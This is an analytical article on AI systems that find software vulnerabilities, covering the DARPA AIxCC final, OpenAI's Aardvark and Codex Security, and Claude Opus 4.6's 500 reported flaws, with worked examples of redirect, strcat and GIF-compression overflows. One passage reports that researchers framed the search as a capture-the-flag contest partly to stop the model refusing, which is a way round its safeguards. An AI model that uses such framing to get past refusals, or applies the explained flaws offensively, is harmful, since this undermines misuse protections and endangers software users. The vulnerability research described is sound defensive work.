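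The 86 per cent is also the combined recall of seven systems. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that Team Atlanta submitted 43 correct proofs, more than any other team, so its recall was at most 68 per cent. It would reach that only if every proof was for a different planted flaw, and the teams' totals also include proofs of real flaws. For instance, Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their system found 28 flaws, of which six were zero-days. The other 22 would give it a recall of about 35 per cent.

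DARPA says the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. It probably counted each project once for every challenge it appeared in, because the 24 projects in the scored challenges total fewer than 10 million lines. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million lines and appeared in seven challenges, so it alone would account for 34 million.

### The cost of a result

According to Carney, the teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on 1.9 million queries to language models. Carney also puts the cost at about $152 per "task success", meaning a successful proof, patch, SARIF assessment or bundle.

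These figures are hard to reconcile. At $152 per success, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues' data contain only around 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed, which works out to about $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw after its system broke down.

DARPA compares the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A fairer comparison would use the cost per distinct planted flaw, about $6,600 for each one found or $8,300 for each one patched. Both are still low compared with the largest bounties. These figures include the cost of seven teams finding many of the same flaws, but leave out the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist had received $2 million.

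### Why Team Atlanta won

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Share of patches correct | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
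| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,800 |

The scores are a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. Team Atlanta earned more than three quarters of its points from patches and bundles. 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing and conventional program analysis, submitted almost as many correct proofs but finished sixth, largely because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

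Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to stability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped gaining ground around the middle of the final. The most likely cause is Wireshark, whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, enough to crash a system that managed its storage badly. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Even Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, silently failed on every challenge that used Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. Team Atlanta felt more relief than excitement at winning, and said the contest had demanded "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new methods.

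Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of its wrong submissions, finishing nine points behind after the organisers deducted 16 points for them. Its system would submit up to two speculative patches for each one backed by a proof, whereas Trail of Bits never submitted a patch without a proof. Theori spent the least per point, at $151 compared with $181 for Trail of Bits and $263 for Team Atlanta, according to Trail of Bits (2025).

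### What language models added to fuzzing

To separate the models' contribution from that of the fuzzers, Zhang and colleagues compared the finalists with parallel fuzzing alone, in which many copies of an ordinary fuzzer share their useful inputs. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that this method missed. Parallel fuzzing could also find the other 32 or so of the 54. Some of these were deliberately easy, because the organisers had included them to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

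The language models probably deserve most of the credit for the 22. Most teams found some flaws that plain fuzzing missed, but only a few had improved their fuzzers in other ways. FuzzingBrain provides the clearest evidence, because it added only language models to parallel fuzzing and still found several of these flaws.

To reach many of the 22, an input had to meet conditions that random changes rarely satisfy. For example, it might have to be a valid PDF containing a form, match a pattern, or still make sense after the program decompressed it. A model can read the code that imposes such a condition and write an input that meets it. Knowing where to look also helped, since 15 of the 22 were in challenges that pointed the systems to recent code changes.

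The finalists also missed some flaws that plain fuzzing found, mostly for mundane reasons. One flaw in the video decoder dav1d needed a sanitizer other than the usual one, and only Trail of Bits used it successfully. Another, in the Linux component systemd, appeared only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, thought the contest should have been harder. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Stenberg called the six flaws planted in curl "rather straight forward". The organisers put one in code for an invented protocol named "totallyfineprotocl" [sic]. Stenberg suspected that many current tools could find all the flaws, but had seen only part of the code and had not looked closely at the other projects.

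Yet neither plain fuzzing nor any finalist succeeded on two of the six flaws. Both were in invented protocols and caused the program to use zero as a memory address, a mistake that is easy to spot when reading the code. But proving them required an input that would come out right after steps such as encryption, and the models kept getting the calculations wrong. A contest that requires proof can therefore undercount the flaws a model would notice. In ordinary use, a maintainer might accept a clear explanation of such a flaw without a working input.

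### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Automatic checks are less reliable for patches than for proofs of a flaw. An input that crashes the original program shows that something is wrong. If that input no longer crashes the patched program, the patch may have removed the flaw, or it may have blocked only one way of reaching it. The patch may also have broken something else.

Zhang and colleagues examined this without the contest's time pressure, using Anthropic's Claude Code and one of Team Atlanta's patching agents. They reviewed by hand the patches that had passed every automatic check, and found mistakes in 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without correcting the error that caused it. One patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

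The best contest systems did better, with 16 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches wrong and 21 per cent of Trail of Bits'. The more accurate systems commonly tested a patch against several proofs, fuzzed the repaired program and asked a model to criticise the fix, but none of these steps eliminated wrong patches. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that researchers later checked 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 per cent were wrong despite passing all automatic validation. Maintainers therefore still have to understand a flaw well enough to judge the patch.

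### Real flaws found during the final

The systems also found flaws in the original code that the organisers had not planted. In August 2025, DARPA reported 18 of these, six in C and 12 in Java. One of the C flaws was in systemd, whose maintainers had already found and patched it independently. The teams produced 11 patches, all for the Java flaws. According to Carney, they wrote three of these without a proof of vulnerability.

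Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 distinct real flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. Most of the Java flaws can crash a program by making it run out of memory or exceed the limit on nested function calls, but they do not let an attacker overwrite memory. The highest count is in Woeste's *Hack to the Future*. Woeste works for OSTIF, a non-profit that helps secure open-source software. OSTIF asked the security firm Ada Logics to check the contest's findings before anyone reported them to maintainers, and the firm reproduced 27.

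Not all of the 27 reproduced issues were vulnerabilities. Apache POI, for instance, warns users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts the program) when it processes documents, so it does not treat exceptions as security flaws. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, but the affected project had not fixed it. Maintainers had fixed others before the reports arrived. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had already given the projects their fuzzing harnesses, which then exposed the same bugs.

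No published account explains why the count rose from 18 to 25 and then to 27. Continued checking may have added some, and people can reasonably disagree about whether two similar crashes are one flaw or two. The number accepted as security flaws would be a better measure of the systems' value to maintainers than any of these totals, but Woeste does not give it.

### The systems after the contest

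DARPA required all the finalists to release their systems as open-source software and, with ARPA-H, offered another $1.4 million to help them apply their work to critical infrastructure. The systems were hard to reuse at first because many depended on the contest's cloud setup. Team Atlanta's researchers at Georgia Tech developed OSS-CRS to solve this problem. According to *OSS-CRS* (2026), the software runs the systems on a user's own computers, limits how much each can spend on language models, and lets them exchange inputs, suspected bugs and patches. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, took over hosting OSS-CRS in April 2026.

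Three of the teams have since used their technology on other open-source projects:

| Team | Flaws reported | Where | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 projects | 43 confirmed by maintainers, 36 of them patched |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, 10 in other software | Not given |

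These total 109, several times as many as in the final. The searches had no common time limit or budget, so they don't show whether the systems improved.

As of February 2026, FuzzingBrain gives the most detail about its finds. The team rated four critical, 18 high and most of the rest medium. In the contest, the team had mainly asked its models to write proofs. For these finds, it had them write new fuzzing harnesses, then ran ordinary fuzzers on each target, typically for 20 hours or more. This suits real projects, where many parts of the code have no harness, but in the final the organisers had excluded the five challenges without one from scoring.

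The team says that fewer than 5 per cent of its findings were false positives, but maintainers had confirmed only 69 per cent by then, and the rest could still prove real or false. Some of the 62 are minor. Two of the six listed for the printing system CUPS appear to be mistakes in fuzzing harnesses, which an attacker could not reach.

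## OpenAI Aardvark, October 2025: a product that watches code as it changes

OpenAI designed Aardvark to stay connected to a project and check every commit its developers add, whereas the systems in DARPA's contest had a few hours to search each project. OpenAI announced Aardvark on 30 October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), after running it for several months on its own code and that of outside partners. Much of the code Aardvark examines belongs to customers, so outsiders can check little beyond the bugs it finds in open-source software.

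### From threat model to patch

When a user connects a repository, the agent reads all of it and writes a threat model, which describes what the software has to protect, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. It then checks the project's past commits, and after that each new one, against the threat model and the rest of the code.

The wider view matters because a commit can create a vulnerability without containing a mistake. In the earlier example of the 10-byte name, the overflow was a bug but not a vulnerability as long as the names came from the administrator's own file. If a developer later adds a sign-up form that passes strangers' names to the same function, an attacker can trigger the overflow, even though the new code is correct.

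When Aardvark finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then writes a patch. Aardvark scans the patch and attaches it to the finding, along with a step-by-step explanation. A person decides whether to apply the patch.

That last decision matters because many patches in DARPA's contest passed every automatic check and were still wrong. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, a post for developers, describes a newer safeguard. Where feasible, the tool adds a test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. Such a test would catch a patch that does nothing, but probably not one like the libavif patch, which stopped a crash but spoiled the colours.

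### Checks that do not protect

OpenAI thinks the hardest vulnerabilities are often in code whose security check doesn't achieve its purpose. Its *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a website that checks an address before decoding it. In an invented version, a site sends each user to a page named in the link after login. To keep users on the site, it accepts only addresses that begin with a single slash. Web addresses can contain codes for characters, and %2F stands for a slash.

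| Step | Ordinary link | Attacker's link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site receives | /account | /%2Fevil.example |
| Does it begin with a single slash? | Yes | Yes |
| The site decodes it | /account | //evil.example |
| The browser opens | The user's account page | The attacker's site |

A browser treats two slashes as the start of another site's address, so the attacker can send users to a fake login page. The web framework Express had a similar flaw in 2024. A static-analysis tool can detect that the check runs before the redirect, but usually can't determine whether the check's result is still valid after decoding.

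The agent tries to prove such a check wrong. It can extract the few lines that handle the address and write a tiny fuzzer for them. For complicated conditions, it can use a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying given equations or rules. Where possible, it then runs a full proof of concept. Although OpenAI said in October that Aardvark did not rely on fuzzing, by March 2026 the agent was choosing to fuzz in some cases. Unlike the AIxCC finalists, it didn't need anyone to supply a harness.

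OpenAI also decided not to give the agent a list of static-analysis warnings to start from, although Theori's RoboDuck starts from one. It worried that the agent would keep returning to places another tool had already searched, and would inherit that tool's assumptions about which checks work. It would also be harder to tell which flaws the agent had found by itself. These are reasonable concerns, but OpenAI published no comparison of the two approaches, and RoboDuck produced the third-highest number of correct proofs in DARPA's final.

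### Continuous scanning and one-off searches

The user chooses how much of the project's history the agent examines. The first scan of a large repository can take several hours, and later scans concentrate on new commits. Each new commit therefore helps the agent decide where to look, as recent changes did for Big Sleep in 2024 and for the finalists in two thirds of DARPA's challenges. The developer who wrote the new code is also likely to remember it, and may be able to fix a flaw before any user installs the code.

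A flaw missed in the first scan, however, may stay hidden until someone changes related code. False alarms also matter more because they continue for as long as the project is active. A team can tolerate sorting through many false alarms once, but may start ignoring a tool that produces them every week.

Continuous scanning also makes totals harder to interpret. Unlike the total from a one-off search, a product's count of findings keeps growing as it gains customers and scans new commits, even if the agent never improves.

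### The 92 per cent result

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that Aardvark had identified 92 per cent of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of "golden" repositories. OpenAI did not say how many vulnerabilities there were, so this recall figure could mean 12 out of 13 or 460 out of 500. If the vulnerabilities were a random sample of a larger population, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 64 to almost 100 per cent in the first case, and from about 89 to 94 per cent in the second.

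OpenAI also did not describe how difficult the flaws were. GPT-5's training data may have included the known flaws and their fixes. Planted flaws can be easy to spot, which was Stenberg's complaint about the ones in curl.

The 92 per cent is not directly comparable with the results of the AIxCC final, where seven systems together found 86 per cent of the flaws and the best single system at most 68 per cent. Those systems had to supply an input that triggered each flaw, within a fixed time and budget, whereas OpenAI said only that Aardvark "identified" its flaws, which could mean that it pointed to the right code. Outsiders can't freely repeat the test. OpenAI released the code of a command-line version in July 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, points out that only approved customers can use the scanner behind it.

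The biggest omission is the number of false alarms. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 per cent of commits introduce bugs, which suggests that few alerts may be correct. If a tool with 92 per cent recall checks 10,000 commits, of which 120 each introduce one vulnerability, it catches about 110 vulnerabilities and misses about 10. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 9,880 commits, which are harmless.

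| Harmless commits wrongly flagged | False alarms | Total alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 49 | 159 | 69% |
| 1% | 99 | 209 | 53% |
| 2% | 198 | 308 | 36% |
| 5% | 494 | 604 | 18% |

Recall is 92 per cent in every row, but a tool that wrongly flags just 2 per cent of harmless commits is right in little more than a third of its alerts. There are so many harmless commits that even this small error rate produces more false alerts than real finds.

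This is why the sandbox is so important to Aardvark's design. If it eliminated three quarters of the false alarms in the 2 per cent row and kept all the real flaws, the true positive rate would rise from 36 to 69 per cent. In practice, the agent will also fail to trigger some real flaws, and hiding all of those would lower recall. OpenAI did not say whether it measured the 92 per cent before or after the sandbox stage.

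### The open-source CVEs

OpenAI also announced in October that ten of the flaws it had found in open-source projects had CVE identifiers, without naming them. When it renamed Aardvark Codex Security on 6 March 2026, OpenAI raised the number to fourteen, "with dual reporting on two", and published a list. The list actually contains 16 identifiers:

| Project | Purpose | Identifiers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
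| Thorium | CISA's platform for analysing suspicious files | 7 | Old login sessions survive a password change |
| GnuTLS | Encrypted connections | 3 | Buffer overflow |
| GOGS | Hosting code on one's own server | 2 | Bypass of two-factor login |
| GnuPG | Encrypting and signing files and email | 2 | Buffer overflow |
| OpenSSL | Encrypted connections | 2 | Buffer overflow |

The two extra identifiers are probably the OpenSSL flaws. The security company AISLE lists both among its discoveries, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of them, CVE-2025-11187, to two AISLE researchers and one person from Metadust, with no mention of OpenAI. Two teams can find the same flaw independently, but adding the two companies' lists together would count it twice.

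Nine of the 16 flaws, those in Thorium and GOGS, are not memory corruption. This is some evidence that the agent's approach finds flaws that fuzzing usually misses. For example, when an old session stays valid after a password change, the program neither crashes nor misuses memory, so a sanitizer won't detect the flaw. Finding it requires understanding that a password change should end old sessions.

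The memory flaws are more familiar. One in GnuPG works like the "Constantinos" overflow. An attacker sends an encrypted email containing an oversized key, and the program that handles private keys copies it into a buffer that is too small. OpenAI reported this flaw in January 2026 and rated its severity high, according to GnuPG's *gpg-agent stack buffer overflow in pkdecrypt using KEM* (2026). GnuPG's developers have marked it as resolved.

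OpenAI presented the whole list as "high impact", but some of the ratings are lower. OpenAI told GnuTLS's developers in a private message, OpenAI's *[Security] Vulnerability in GnuTLS SCT extension parsing*, that the flaw might pose "a medium risk". OpenSSL rated CVE-2025-11187 as moderate.

Some of these finds also predate the product. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32990 gnutls* (2025) records one of the GnuTLS flaws, rated medium, on 15 April 2025, almost four months before OpenAI released GPT-5. An earlier or unreleased model may have found it, and we don't know how much people helped. The list therefore shows that OpenAI's AI-assisted research found real flaws in important software, but it is weaker evidence about the agent customers received.

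### Codex Security's findings and fixes

In its March announcement, OpenAI also reported that Codex Security had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in beta testers' repositories over the previous 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. These totals appear to exclude the open-source flaws, because OpenAI described its open-source work separately and the flaws in GnuTLS and GnuPG had been reported before the 30 days began. The Hacker News (2026), which reported that the totals included them, appears to have misread the announcement.

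These 11,353 findings are closer to candidates than to publicly recorded vulnerabilities. The agent tests a finding in a sandbox only "where possible". According to OpenAI's documentation, it "tests or otherwise checks" each candidate and notes any gaps in the proof, so some findings may have had a working proof of concept and others only an argument. OpenAI did not report how many the testers had confirmed. Anthropic's 500 flaws had all been validated, so the two totals do not show that Codex Security found over 20 times as many real flaws.

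The total is also surprisingly high given OpenAI's own estimate that 1.2 per cent of commits introduce bugs. At that rate, about 14,400 of these commits would have introduced bugs, and the critical and high-severity findings alone equal almost four fifths of that number. The testers' code may have been worse than average, some commits may have contained several flaws, or some findings could have been false or overrated.

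OpenAI said accuracy had improved during the beta. False positive rates had fallen by more than half, and the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90 per cent. In one case, noise had fallen by 84 per cent over repeated scans of the same repositories. Without the starting values, it's hard to know how accurate the tool had become. If 80 per cent of its alerts were once false, halving that would still leave 40 per cent, whereas a fall from 10 to 5 per cent would make it very reliable.

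The scaffold may not account for all of the results, because the models were also improving quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

OpenAI's later figures count fixes:

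| Date in 2026 | Published figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March | 792 critical and 10,561 high | Findings by the agent over 30 days |
| 14 April | More than 3,000 critical and high | Fixed vulnerabilities to which the tool "contributed" |
| 22 June | More than 70,000 | Findings that people marked as fixed |
| 22 June | More than 500,000 | Findings automatically judged to be fixed |

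The April figure comes from OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) and covers the weeks since the March launch. It is better evidence of real flaws than the March count, because developers rarely fix something they believe is harmless. We can't divide one by the other to get a true positive rate, because the two figures cover different periods and probably different customers.

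The June figures are from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which also reports that the tool had by then scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases. That works out to about seven times the beta's monthly rate, and most of the increase presumably came from new customers. The 70,000 findings that people marked as fixed are more informative, but OpenAI gave no severity ratings for them. It also did not explain how it decides automatically that a finding is fixed. A flaw might disappear, for instance, because a developer deleted the code for an unrelated reason. OpenAI's developer post, written after the command-line tool's release in July, still cites the June total for commits.

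By June OpenAI was saying that the bottleneck was patching flaws rather than finding them, and it acknowledged that many reports reaching maintainers were false positives. It started Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest. The program pays security researchers to check findings and patches and remove duplicates before maintainers see them. More than 30 projects signed up, including curl and Python. The first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues for review and dozens of merged patches, with more on the way.

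## Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: how the 500 flaws were found

Anthropic built almost nothing around Claude Opus 4.6 for the search it announced on 5 February 2026, partly because it wanted to know what the model could do by itself. OpenAI's Aardvark, by contrast, is a product with a fixed series of stages. Carlini and colleagues described how they checked the flaws and gave three examples, but wrote little about the search. Carlini gave some more details the following month in an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026).

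### The set-up

Claude worked in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) containing the latest version of an open-source project. The machine also had Python, standard command-line utilities, and vulnerability analysis tools such as debuggers and fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues gave the model no special instructions for using these tools and no scaffold with built-in knowledge of how to find flaws.

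The team uses "custom harness" to mean the scaffold it did without, and SC Media (2026) uses similar words. This is confusing because most of the targets came with fuzzing harnesses. Carlini said on Security Cryptography Whatever that the 500 flaws came mostly from projects in Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The team ran Claude on each harness instead of a fuzzer and asked it for an input that would make AddressSanitizer report an error. Claude therefore started with a ready-made way to pass inputs to the software, as the finalists in DARPA's contest did.

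The team chose these projects so that nobody could dismiss the results as flaws in untested code. Fuzzers had been running on them for years, so any new crash was probably one that fuzzers had trouble finding. For the same reason, Carlini was fairly sure that Claude hadn't just run a fuzzer and reported the result. The records of its work also supported this, since Claude usually read the code, "to an annoying degree", and used the tools less than Carlini would have liked. It was particularly clumsy with the debugger. It had trouble typing commands into a running session, so it would restart the program, replay all its earlier commands and add one more.

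Carlini thought a better scaffold would almost certainly have found more flaws, but he expected a stronger model to arrive before anyone could finish building that scaffold.

The team ran Claude about 20 times on each entry point, meaning each place where a harness feeds inputs to the software. At some entry points, only two of the 20 runs found a bug. If Claude had a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in each run, and the runs were independent, it would have a 41 per cent chance of finding that flaw in five runs and an 88 per cent chance in 20. If the chance per run were 1 per cent, 20 runs would still miss the flaw about four times out of five. The total of 500 therefore depends partly on how many times the team repeated the search, and more runs would probably have raised it.

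Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* links the 500 flaws to a different method, in which Carlini gives Claude the same short prompt for every source file in a project, changing only the starting file, and then asks Claude to verify the resulting reports. Carlini does work this way, but on the podcast he described it as a more recent approach and called the OSS-Fuzz search "a somewhat old project". Ptacek's success rate of "almost 100%" is for the file-by-file method, so it shouldn't be applied to the 500.

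### What the researchers asked Claude to do

Some press accounts made Claude sound more independent than it was. Axios reported that it had found the flaws "with little to no prompting", and Gadget Review wrote in *Claude AI Uncovers 500+ Critical Bugs, Sending Open-Source Developers Into Patch Mode* that it had done so "without any human guidance". Readers could easily conclude that nobody had asked the model to look for flaws.

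Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Fortune that the researchers gave Claude the goal of finding security flaws in selected software and let it choose its own methods, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*. Carlini described a more specific prompt, which presented the work as a capture-the-flag contest in which the goal was to trigger AddressSanitizer. So people picked the software, the type of flaw and the test for success, and Claude worked out how to find the flaws.

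The team used the contest story partly to stop Claude from refusing. Carlini also said the team used the same model that Anthropic sells to the public, so an attacker could try the same prompt. Anthropic responded by releasing Opus 4.6 with new "probes", which measure activity inside the model as it writes a response and are meant to detect misuse for cyberattacks. The company said it might also block suspicious traffic in real time, and admitted that this would hinder some legitimate research.

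### From crashes to validated flaws

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory corruption because it usually causes a crash or a sanitizer report, which makes it relatively easy to confirm. A logic error, such as the surviving login sessions in Thorium, causes neither, so someone has to decide whether the program's behaviour is wrong.

Because of this restriction, the 500 are little evidence of how well Claude finds other kinds of flaw, such as the nine of the 16 on OpenAI's list that did not involve memory. But Claude could find other kinds too. Carlini later pointed Opus 4.6 at web publishing software, and it found a critical flaw in a popular program called Ghost that let a stranger take over an administrator's account. There was no automatic test for that kind of flaw, so Carlini had to check the findings by hand.

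The checks on the memory flaws went in this order:

1. The team passed Claude's input to a second copy of the program, running in a separate virtual machine, and looked for a crash or a sanitizer report.
2. Claude criticised the crashes that remained, removed duplicates and ranked them again by priority.
3. Anthropic's own security researchers validated each flaw in the first round and wrote the patches by hand.
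4. As the number of findings grew, Anthropic brought in outside researchers to help with validation and patches.

The separate machine matters because Claude could have altered its own copy of the program while experimenting. A crash on a clean copy is good evidence of a real bug, but much weaker evidence of a serious vulnerability. Many crashes happen because a program tries to read from address zero, which usually just stops the program. Carlini recalled that in a separate search of Firefox, the browser's developers confirmed all of the more than 100 crashing inputs as bugs but gave CVEs to only about 22.

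The fuzzing harnesses also led to misleading crashes. Some of Claude's inputs crashed the software only because the harness called it in a way that no real program would. In other cases the bug was in the harness itself, and Claude reported it repeatedly. Some harnesses for JavaScript engines placed the input inside quoted text. Claude worked out how to close the quotation early and run its own commands, which crashed the program around the engine without revealing a flaw in the engine. The sanitizer can't distinguish these crashes from useful ones, so the later steps had to remove them.

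Claude did the first round of this sorting. If it wrongly dismissed a serious flaw, the researchers may never have looked at it. They said they designed the process to keep false positives low, because maintainers would have to deal with every report. Claude may therefore have found more real flaws than the 500 Anthropic announced.

A person then validated every flaw in the total, according to Axios. The validators either worked for Anthropic or were helping it, so in February outsiders mostly had to trust the company's figure. Writing the patches by hand was a sensible precaution, since many AI-written patches in DARPA's contest passed every automatic test but were still wrong.

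### GhostScript: a fix in only one place

GhostScript processes PDF files and files in PostScript, a language for describing printed pages. Claude tried fuzzing it and then reading through the code, but found nothing significant either way. It then looked through the Git history, the project's record of past changes, and soon found a commit that dealt with a security problem.

Claude studied the commit's changes, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one that was still unprotected. It then quickly built a file that crashed GhostScript.

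A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a function has room for 16 numbers and relies on whatever code calls it to check how many there are. Two parts of the program call it, one when displaying a font and one when saving it. Someone reports a crash while displaying a font with 20 numbers, so a developer adds a check to the display code. The same font still overruns the space when the program saves it. (The real error seems to have gone in the other direction. SC Media calls it a stack buffer underflow, so the program strayed before the start of a buffer.)

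This is variant analysis, which Google's researchers had used with Big Sleep in 2024. They chose the commits and told the agent to look for related problems, whereas Claude turned to the commit history by itself after two other methods had failed. That is an advance in independence, but we know only about the run that Anthropic chose to publish, and Claude may have given up after fuzzing in others.

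The example confused several readers. Axios wrote that Claude discovered the flaw and then checked whether a similar one existed elsewhere, but the similar one was Claude's discovery. In journalist Dan Goodin's social media thread *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, a commenter cited a CVE from 2024 and accused Anthropic of taking credit for a flaw that GhostScript's developers had already fixed.

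Claude used the old fix only as a clue, so this otherwise serious objection is mistaken. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, identified what appears to be the new fix and found that no official release of GhostScript yet contained it, the latest being from September 2025. The developers had evidently needed to change the code again, long after the fix the commenter had in mind.

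### OpenSC: adding text without checking the space

OpenSC is a set of tools for smart cards, such as identity cards with a chip. As with GhostScript, Claude made no progress by fuzzing the code or reading it through. It then searched for calls to functions that often cause vulnerabilities, and found code that called one of them, strcat, several times in a row.

The C function strcat adds one piece of text to the end of another. It does not check whether the result fits in the buffer, so the programmer has to. In this invented example, a program builds a device's name in a 16-byte buffer. The buffer also needs room for the extra byte that C uses to mark the end of a text.

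| Call | Text added | Text so far | Bytes needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | "Smart" | Smart | 6 |
| Second | " card" | Smart card | 11 |
| Third | " reader" | Smart card reader | 18 |

Each piece would easily fit in the buffer on its own, but the third call writes two bytes past the end, so checking only the length of each piece won't prevent the overflow.

Carlini and colleagues found that existing fuzzers had seldom run the faulty line in OpenSC, because the program reaches it only after several conditions are met. A fuzzer spends most of its time on code that is easy to reach, while Claude could pick out a suspicious line and work backwards to the conditions needed to reach it.

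Still, this is the least impressive of the three examples. Programmers have known for decades that strcat is dangerous, and a simple text search will list every use of it. A commenter in Goodin's thread pointed out that existing scanners should have flagged this code, and they may well have. It is harder to decide which flagged calls can actually overflow, and most tools that flag every strcat leave that to the developer.

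OpenSC's developers don't seem to have been very worried. They replaced strcat with strlcat, a similar function that cuts off any text that doesn't fit in the buffer. Schwartz (2026), replying to Malcolm on a security mailing list, quoted the stated reason for the change, that strcat is "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". Schwartz concluded that the developers thought the change was pointless and made it only to stop the reports.

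That reading is plausible, but the quoted comment doesn't say the overflow was impossible. It may just express annoyance at a function that attracts so many warnings. Carlini and colleagues say they validated every flaw. They could have answered Schwartz by publishing an input that triggers the OpenSC overflow, but they published the code without one.

### CGIF: compressed data that grows

CGIF is a small library that other programs use to create GIF images. Carlini and colleagues were more surprised that Claude proved this flaw existed than that it found it, because the proof depends on how GIF compression works.

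The method is called LZW. The compression program, or encoder, keeps a dictionary that starts with one entry for each colour. It finds the longest series of upcoming pixels already in the dictionary and outputs that entry's number, called a code. It then adds a new entry for that series plus the next pixel. As patterns repeat, a single code can represent more and more pixels.

According to the documentation of *flexiGIF*, a program for making GIF files smaller, the dictionary can hold at most 4,096 entries. When it is full, the encoder can output a special "clear code" and start again with only the colours. The official GIF specification, which Project Nayuki reproduces, lets the encoder choose when to do this, or keep using the full dictionary unchanged, and CGIF cleared the full dictionary.

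CGIF had to reserve memory for the codes before their number was known. Carlini and colleagues say it relied on the compressed data always being smaller than the original. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), a later public record of what appears to be the same flaw, gives the formula as one code per pixel, plus a clear code at the start and an end code. This left enough room for the pixels, since every code represents at least one pixel and most represent several, but none for the clear codes in the middle.

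In a simplified example of the problem, an image has eight pixels in four colours, A to D, and the dictionary has room for only four new entries. The library reserves space for ten codes, eight for the pixels and one each for the start and end.

For the pixels ABCDACBD, the encoder outputs A and stores AB, outputs B and stores BC, outputs C and stores CD, then outputs D and stores DA. The dictionary is now full, so the encoder outputs a clear code and starts again. The remaining pixels, ACBD, contain no repeated pair either, so they need four more codes. The total is eleven codes, eight for the pixels and three others, which is one more than the buffer can hold.

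| Image | Codes for pixels | Clear codes in the middle | Total, with start and end | Space reserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAAAAAAA | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| AAABCDAB | 7 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| ABCDACBD | 8 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The second image also fills the dictionary but causes no overflow. After the first pixel, the encoder has stored AA, so it can represent the next two pixels with one code. That saving makes up for the clear code.

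Full coverage wouldn't reveal the flaw because the second image runs every line and takes every branch that the third does, including the code that clears the dictionary. Coverage therefore gives a fuzzer no signal to try the third.

A random image with 256 colours is unlikely to trigger the overflow. The colours and the two special codes take up 258 of the dictionary's 4,096 entries, which leaves 3,838. An image of about 62 by 62 pixels could fill these and overflow the buffer, but only if the encoder never came across a pair of colours already in the dictionary, because one match is enough to prevent the overflow. There are 65,536 possible pairs, so in an image of random pixels the chance that the next pair is already in the dictionary rises from zero to almost 6 per cent as the dictionary fills, and averages about 3 per cent. The encoder would therefore find around 110 matches before it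 had to output a clear code.

Someone who understands the rule can write a short program that arranges the pixels so no pair repeats. Carlini made a similar point on Security Cryptography Whatever about data formats that contain a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data to detect errors. A fuzzer will almost never guess a valid checksum, but Claude can write a few lines of Python to calculate it. The flaws behind such obstacles are often ordinary.

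To exploit the flaw in CGIF, an attacker would need to control the pixels that a program passes to the library. The attacker might do this by uploading a picture to a website that converts images to GIFs.

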